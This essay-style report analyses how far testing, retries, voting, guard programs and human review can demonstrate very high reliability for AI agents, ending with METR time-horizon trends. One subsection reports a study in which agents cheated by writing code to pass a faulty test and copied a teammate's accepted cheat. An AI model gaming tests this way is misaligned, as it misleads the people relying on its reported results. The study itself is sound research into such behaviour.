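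According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. More generally, its chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s). To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, a program must already have run for a billion hours without failing. The same formula works approximately for tasks. An agent that has processed 1,000 refunds without a mistake has a 50% chance of getting the next 1,000 right and a 10% chance of getting the next 9,000 right.

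Combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often, engineers could still test the programs for a century and probably never see it happen.

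Standards bodies have mostly accepted these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software for its top level, SIL 4, but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way. Aviation standards set objectives for the development process instead. Littlewood and Strigini harshly criticised this approach, writing that regulators require a very low failure probability and, when nobody can prove it, accept "some other, insufficient method of certification".

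### The distance a self-driving car has to cover

Cars have a much less demanding target than aircraft computers, but testing them is still slow. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. According to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND research organisation, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

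That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so only about 3.9 million injury-free miles are needed under the rule of three.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. By September 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (*Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, Slashdot, 2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars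 had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 185 crashes are enough to measure the crash rate to within about 14%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and traffic. Loupia also cautions that the result depends on the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The two studies count different kinds of crash, but both show a large improvement.

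Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died, 271 million miles would barely be enough to demonstrate a low death rate. Waymo also collected most of this evidence from cars already in service, so it came too late to help decide whether to let them onto the road.

### Errors in the answer key

More runs are of little use if the grading is wrong. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A correct agent that failed every faulty task could have scored at most 52%, or 0.3 nines. The real maximum was probably higher, since an agent can still pass some tasks with ambiguous instructions.

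Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy rose significantly when the faulty tasks were removed. Predictability scores rose too, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, because a task that the grader always marks wrong still counts as perfectly consistent.

Testers can correct false failures by hand. In a test of 3,000 tasks, a 1% error rate in the answer key would produce about 30 false failures, few enough for a person to investigate. False passes are harder to find, because someone would have to check thousands of apparent successes.

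The effect of false passes depends on their cause. If a grader misses half of all failures at random, the true failure rate is twice the measured one, so reliability is only 0.3 of a nine lower than measured. But if the grader can never detect some type of failure, such as a skipped identity check, no amount of testing with it can put an upper limit on how often that type happens.

### New versions and new uses

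All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as saying that the RAND report's conclusion is right but assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

AI companies replace their models every few months, and the count of tasks tested starts again with each new version. If a company's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and gets a new model every four months, each version completes 120,000 tasks. If somebody checked every result and found no failures, that would support 4.6 nines. To show nine nines before each replacement, the company would have to handle 25 million tasks a day.

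A company that replaces its agent's model can't simply add the old model's tasks to the new model's record, even though the new model usually performs better on benchmarks and the company can rerun its old tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do. Replacing a language model is a much bigger change than a repair. The old record still has some value as a guide to what to expect.

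Changes in use have a similar effect. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. If 1% of next month's requests are of a new kind, the agent could fail at all of them. Even a long record without failures on the old requests then supports a claim of at most 99% reliability. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for this reason.

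### How far other evidence can go

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that the reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. Littlewood and Strigini thought it absurd to apply one limit to everything, and they rejected the common reading of their work as proof that nobody can demonstrate more than four or five nines for software. For agents, too, the answer depends on the job, so any estimate is rough.

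Bayesian statistics lets a tester combine earlier evidence with new results. In the method that Littlewood and Strigini use, the tester treats earlier knowledge as if it were *a* failures in *b* earlier trials. After *n* new trials with *x* failures, the expected failure rate is (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *n*). Suppose an agent's previous version failed once in 2,000 runs and the tester gives that record half weight, so that *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1,000. If the new version then completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% bound on its failure rate is about 0.05%, or 3.3 nines, compared with about 0.1%, or three nines, from the new runs alone.

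A tester can expect to gain little more than a few tenths of a nine from this method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an engineer who tests a system for only a thousand hours can believe its typical time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed it before the test began. Agents' earlier results, often a success rate near 80%, give no grounds for such confidence.

A developer's track record doesn't add much evidence either. If the same methods have produced n products, all of them reliable, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will also be reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

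**Simulated and accelerated testing.** Agents are easier to test in large numbers than the systems Butler and Finelli studied, for which they thought testing more than ten copies would rarely be practical. If each task takes five minutes, 10,000 copies of an agent could finish three billion tasks in less than three years. It is harder to find three billion different tasks that resemble the job and have correct answers. As Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011, once it is easy to run many tests, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the answer key are right.

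Rabanser and colleagues propose benchmarks that generate new tasks by changing names, formats and faults. These would help expose fragile agents, but a million variations on 26 situations still cover only 26 situations. Testers also cannot get results faster by adding stress, as they might with a metal part. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, and testers have no general way to make such combinations more likely.

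Simulation can probably demonstrate about three nines of reliability (99.9%) for a narrow job whose answers people have checked carefully. It might demonstrate four or five nines where a program can work out the right answer to any generated task, such as the total on an invoice. These figures apply to the simulated job, and reliability on the real job could be quite different.

**Staged release with monitoring.** A company can start an agent on a few tasks where mistakes do little harm, check the results, and give it more work if it does well. This avoids the largest weakness of simulation because the requests are real. The strength of the evidence depends on how many results somebody checks. A company that checks 50 randomly chosen results a day for four months has 6,000, enough to demonstrate 3.3 nines if they are all correct. It can demonstrate higher reliability for failures that are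 reported without a check, as when a customer complains about a double charge. A service with a million tasks a day could gather enough evidence for six nines against such failures in three days, if every affected customer complained.

The drawback is that real people suffer the failures. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, if the agent has not yet failed, the company has about an even chance of seeing the first failure each time it doubles the agent's total number of tasks. That is acceptable for refunds, since the company can stop the agent and pay the customer back, but it is not an acceptable way to find out whether an agent would cause a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society might allow a system into service before anyone has shown that it meets the final target, but they regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

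Engineers can put a small program between a customer service agent and the company's systems and prove that the program never lets through a refund larger than the original payment. The proof holds whatever the agent does, as long as every refund goes through the program. Such proofs cover only narrow properties, since nobody can write down a complete definition of good customer service and prove that a language model meets it.

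Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of a system, which may not match the system itself. A tester can allow for this by estimating the chance that the program is imperfect. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, build on work by Littlewood and Rushby that pairs two different systems in this way, without having to measure how far their failures depend on each other. For an agent and its guard, the calculation is

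P(forbidden action) ≤ P(agent attempts it) × P(guard is imperfect)

If an agent attempts an excessive refund in one task out of a hundred, and engineers are 99.9% sure that the guard is perfect, the risk of an excessive refund going through is at most one in 100,000 per task, which is five nines of reliability. A more careful agent or a simpler guard could raise that to six nines. The 99.9% is a judgement, though, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

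The five nines apply only to that one rule. The guard would still allow a refund of the right size to the wrong customer, and the company would have to measure how often that happens by checking the agent's work.

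## Whether retries, checks and human review can supply the missing nines

A guard program that blocks excessive refunds can add three nines to an agent's reliability, but only against that one mistake. Backups, which let aircraft makers build reliable systems from less reliable parts, protect more broadly. Companies can try the same with agents by letting them retry, having several vote, or having a model or a person review the work. In most experiments, the gains have been much smaller than the rapid improvement each method offers in theory, because agents and their checkers tend to fail on the same tasks.

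### Retrying until a checker accepts the work

Suppose an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p. A checker accepts every correct result but also lets through a share m of the wrong ones, and the agent tries again whenever the checker rejects its work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the accepted result is wrong is

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

If a checker accepts every correct result but misses 10% of failures, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time will have errors in 0.52% of its accepted results. That is almost one nine better than the 5% error rate without a checker. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, 2.4% of accepted results will be wrong.

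A perfect checker lets no wrong result through, so the only risk is that the agent runs out of attempts, which is the situation pass@k describes. If the checker is imperfect, every attempt is another chance for it to accept a wrong result. The worst case is a task the agent can't do at all. It will keep trying until the checker makes a mistake, so every result the checker accepts will be wrong.

Retries work best against temporary faults, such as a database timeout that will probably clear by the next call. They help less when the agent itself is wrong, because an agent that misread a refund policy will probably misread it again. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, made software tools fail at random while agents handled simulated scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. Agents with simple retry logic recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). Agents that also reflected in writing on what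 had gone wrong recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). There is no sign that reflection helped, though the samples are too small to show that it hurt, and the models are old.

### A reviewer with the same blind spot

If an agent fails 5% of its tasks and a reviewer misses 10% of those failures, 0.5% of tasks still go wrong (0.05 × 0.10), so the reviewer has added one nine.

This assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to miss any failure. Suppose instead that 30% of the agent's failures come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, such as the same misreading of a clause in the refund policy. The reviewer never notices those and misses 10% of the rest:

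0.05 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 1.85%

The reviewer now adds only 0.4 of a nine, and more reviewers with the same blind spot add almost nothing:

| Number of reviewers | Failures left, no shared blind spot | Failures left, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.85% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1.54% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 1.50% |

A company could easily miss this blind spot. If it tests the reviewer by planting made-up mistakes, the reviewer may well catch 90% of them, and the company will expect a failure rate of 0.5%. To find the blind spot, it has to test the reviewer on mistakes the agent actually made.

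Engineers have a standard way to calculate the effect, the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s. Each copy of a component fails with probability q, and a share β of its failures are common-cause failures, which strike every copy at once. The probability that all n copies fail is then approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

Extra copies shrink the second term but not the first, so the failure probability can't fall below βq. Redundancy can therefore add at most −log10(β) nines, which is two if β is 1%, one if it is 10% and about half of one if it is 30%. IEC 61508's checklist for estimating β in electronic hardware gives values between 0.5% and 10%, so a hardware engineer can hope for one or two nines from backups.

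### Majority voting

Voting doesn't need a checker that can recognise a right answer. If three agents each fail independently with probability q, and they can only be right or wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3q² − 2q³

| One agent fails | Majority of three fails | Gain in nines |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 0.73% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.03% | 1.5 |

Voting helps the least reliable agents least, and it makes the result worse if each agent fails more than half the time. Real votes can do better than the formula predicts when wrong agents give different answers and so split their votes. But voting requires a program that can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for refund amounts and hard for market reports.

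A vote also can't correct mistakes that all the agents share. If each agent fails 5% of the time and 30% of those failures are common to every agent, at least 1.5% of results will be wrong however many agents vote.

### Programs written separately still fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get extra nines by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on the output, a method called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished.

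The programs then went through a million more tests. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected, given their individual failure rates, if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson had taken great care over the specification and didn't blame it. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong in similar ways. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics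 had described it inaccurately. They had never said the method was useless, only that it might be less reliable than the theory predicts.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. These programs averaged 387 failures in a million tests, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. Two or more failed together in 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

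Most of the failures came from one geometric calculation. The program had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language or the agent system didn't prevent this error. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios of programs, average failures fell from 387 per million for a single program to 131 per million for a trio. Most of the benefit came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed only about 0.3 times per million, and voting would have added three nines of reliability instead of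 half a nine.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain on a wider range of work. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest-style problems, and having five programs vote raised the share solved correctly from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

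### Different models make the same mistakes

The same problem arises when one language model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have correlation ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when the first model makes every error the second does. For two models with the same low failure rate, ρ is almost equal to the share of one model's failures that the other repeats, so it serves the same purpose as β.

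Researchers have measured this correlation mostly on judges, which are models that grade or compare other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42. A leading judge paired with a weaker judge whose weights are public had a correlation of only 0.07. For two models that each fail 5% of the time, the formula gives:

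| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Gain over one model, in nines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 1.3 |
| 0.07 (leading and weaker judge) | 0.58% | 0.9 |
| 0.42 (two leading judges) | 2.2% | 0.3 |

A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. A reviewer that errs 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would leave 1.6% of the results wrong, compared with 2.2% with the second leading judge, but it would raise more false alarms.

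Choosing a reviewer model from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models from five families judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so more accurate models may be worse at catching one another's remaining mistakes.

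Large panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The formula for effective trials also gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli's judges were mostly models from 2025 or earlier. People also disagree about many of these sentences, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

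Models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

Neither voting among models nor picking one model for each question can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong, as Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%) and on 7.9% of programming tasks. Even a perfect selector would reach only about 1.3 nines on the mathematics. Some of the 17 may be errors in the answer key, which would raise that limit.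 Chen's selectors fell far short of it because the wording of a question gave little clue to which model would be right.

Models' errors overlap most in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The correlation is between the sizes of errors, not between right and wrong answers, so it can't be used in the formula above.

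### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

In all of these experiments the models worked separately. Agents that share a workspace can also pass mistakes to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct program anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the faulty test.

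In Vaid's main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. If three agents vote independently and each cheats 7% of the time, a cheat wins the majority about 1.4% of the time, but this rises to 99% if each cheats 94% of the time. The voting formula is correct in both cases, but the 1.4% figure uses the failure rate of agents working alone.

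Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though that earlier cheat was almost always marked as rejected. The reviewer kept nearly all cheats out of the final output but didn't stop cheating from spreading among the agents, so it had far more cheats to catch.

Some measures worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and two after a second warning. Giving the next problem to a fresh agent that had only the previous agent's notes removed most of the tendency to cheat again. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't measure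 how often agents copy or repeat cheats in ordinary work. But they give companies a good reason to keep voters and reviewers from seeing one another's answers.

### A million steps without an error

The best result for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single mistake ruins it.

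Their system, MAKER, sent a separate request for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each request contained the rules, a complete strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER included in the next request. MAKER left out the rest of the game's history so that a long record couldn't cause the model to make mistakes.

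MAKER repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model's error rate was of the order of one in a thousand per move. With exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Failure rate per move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
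|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Accepting a move only once it leads by three votes raises reliability per move from three nines to nine, and takes about three times as many model calls as asking once. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer puzzles would need only slightly more votes per move.

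MAKER solved the puzzle in a million moves without a mistake. By the rule of three, that result demonstrates a failure rate of at most about three in a million, or 5.5 nines. This is fewer than the nine nines in the formula but far above any agent's score on realistic work.

MAKER chose each move by voting and never checked whether the move was right. Voting was enough because every position in the puzzle has exactly one correct next move under the given strategy, which lets a program count votes by looking for identical answers. The moves are also about equally easy, and the model's mistakes were close to random. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

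Even here, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the model's answers were too long or badly formatted. MAKER therefore discarded such answers, which removed many of these shared errors, though one move still took 18 votes to settle.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle and that they had supplied the strategy. In a preliminary test, they let agents break up multiplication problems for themselves. With enough votes, the agents solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

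Voting did much worse on a slightly harder puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. They too supplied the strategy and split the game into single moves. OpenAI's o4-mini completed a 143-move version in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with it. On a 168-move version, the rates fell to 0% and 16%.

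The model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few positions wrong more than half the time. In those positions, voting makes errors more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote, it is the first to reach a three-vote lead only 23% of the time, and the first to reach a ten-vote lead less than 2% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the model plan eight moves ahead when votes disagreed, which raised the success rates to 100% and 56%. Different models also had trouble with different positions, so a mix of models might do better than copies of one model.

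Office work differs more from the Towers of Hanoi than Checkers Jumping does. A customer-service agent has to work out what the customer wants, has no list of correct steps to follow, and could give many good replies that rarely match word for word. MAKER's result is strong evidence that voting can make a simple operation extremely reliable, but it doesn't show how reliable voting would make a whole conversation about a refund.

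### What human reviewers miss

People learn from different experience than language models do, so a human reviewer's mistakes should overlap less with an agent's than another model's would. But nuclear analysts using THERP assume that someone who checks another person's routine work against written instructions misses 10% of the mistakes. They assume 1% if the checker has to do something active, such as taking a separate measurement.

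Reviewers miss more when mistakes are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of agents' work behaved the same way, most of an agent's improvement would still reach the customer, but the reviewer would contribute less and less:

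| Agent's failure rate | Failures the reviewer misses | Failures left | Gain from review, in nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 0.5 |

Reviewing a refund decision isn't the same as searching a picture, so the exact figures won't carry over. Airports deal with the problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A company could similarly plant known agent errors in the work its reviewers see.

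Seeing the agent's answer can also lead a reviewer to repeat its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A reviewer can avoid this by deciding before looking at the agent's answer, but then the company is paying a person to do the whole job again. Even having two people work independently only halved the error rate for data entry in the clinical data that Garza and colleagues reviewed.

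Review also takes time. In a trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The tools in that trial are now old, and newer agents produce far more output to review.

The cost of catching each mistake rises as agents improve. Suppose a review takes three minutes. If the agent fails 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of the failures, the company pays for 67 minutes of review per mistake caught. If the agent fails once in a thousand tasks and the reviewer catches 70% of the failures, it pays for 71 hours. That may be worthwhile for drug prescriptions, but hardly for small refunds. A company can reduce the cost by reviewing only doubtful cases, if the agent's confidence or some other signal can identify them.

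### Where checks gain whole nines

The measured gains vary from more than two nines to less than nothing:

| Method and task | Gain in nines |
|---|---|
| Voting on single moves in the Towers of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | at least 2.5 |
| Retrying after temporary tool faults (Gupta) | 0.7, against those faults only |
| Three agent-written programs voting (Ron and colleagues) | 0.5 |
| Two people entering data separately (Garza and colleagues) | 0.3 |
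| Five model-written programs voting (Nogueira and colleagues) | 0.1 |
| Nine judges voting, compared with the best one (Kohli) | about 0 |
| Fifteen models voting on Colombian law, compared with the best one | −0.2 |

Checks add whole nines of reliability when the right result is fully specified and the check doesn't depend on the same judgement as the work. A program can recalculate an invoice total, confirm that a booking exists in the database, or compare records before and after a transfer between systems. If an agent fails 5% of the time and such a program misses 1% of its mistakes, only one task in 2,000 still goes wrong, a gain of two nines. Voting can bring a similar improvement when a job is split into small, uniform steps with exact answers.

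A second model that reads the same request and policy as the first will usually add only a fraction of a nine to reliability. This applies to interpreting rules, answering ambiguous requests, doing research and writing reports. If a customer's message could mean two things, five more models will probably choose the same meaning as the first. Asking the customer is a better check, because the answer contains information that none of the models had.

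In many jobs, a program can check only part of the work. A refund agent has to calculate an amount, which a program can check, and decide whether the customer is entitled to it, which often takes judgement. If the agent fails 5% of the time, and a program catches the half of those failures that are wrong amounts, the failure rate falls to 2.5%, a gain of only 0.3 of a nine. To gain a whole nine, the company's checks have to catch 90% of all failures, including errors of judgement.

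## How fast failure rates have been falling

Where checks add only a fraction of a nine, the rest of the required reliability has to come from better agents. METR's time horizons are the longest record of how quickly agents improve. The horizons for a 50% success rate have grown more than two hundredfold since 2023, but 50% is only 0.3 nines, so they don't directly show how fast rare failures are disappearing.

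### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR then runs each agent six times on every task, has reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

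p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p(t) is 80%.

A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also describes the success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

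The tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The people timed on the tasks were also as unfamiliar with each project as a new hire would be, so someone who already knew the project would probably have been faster.

METR put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 4 minutes and its 80% horizon at 37 seconds. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 almost three years later, in February 2026, and METR put its horizons at 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Later figures, such as those in Naam's comparison, are conversions from other benchmarks.

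From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, a rate METR (2026) confirmed in January with a larger set of tasks. Growth has since been faster. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's latest update, published in November 2026. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

The update also includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the judgement tasks. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fast doubling therefore describes work that a program can mark as right or wrong.

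### Which parts of the trend are solid

When other people have recalculated METR's results, the doubling time has changed little, but the horizons have changed much more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

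The human completion times are least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. As agents complete nearly all the shorter tasks, the results depend increasingly on these estimates and on modelling choices. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

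Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI whatever their length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

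The 80% horizon is much less certain than the 50% one. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Very hard tasks then lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, which makes 80% horizons about ten times shorter than METR's. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, the result was 5 minutes instead of 42. People who work on METR's estimates replied that a curve fitted to all the tasks already reflects the spread in difficulty. One of them, a statistician, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Analysts working from much the same data therefore disagree more than tenfold about the horizon, even at 80% success.

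### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR says it stops at 80% because a 99% horizon would need many more tasks. They would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. The result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks, too. In a set of 228 equally weighted tasks, a single wrong answer key adds 0.4 percentage points to the failure rate, almost half of the 1 point that a 99% success rate allows.

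METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. As METR (2026) acknowledged in January, the logistic curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the range separately, and the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. Getting better at very long tasks flattens the curve, which can even lower an agent's 80% horizon.

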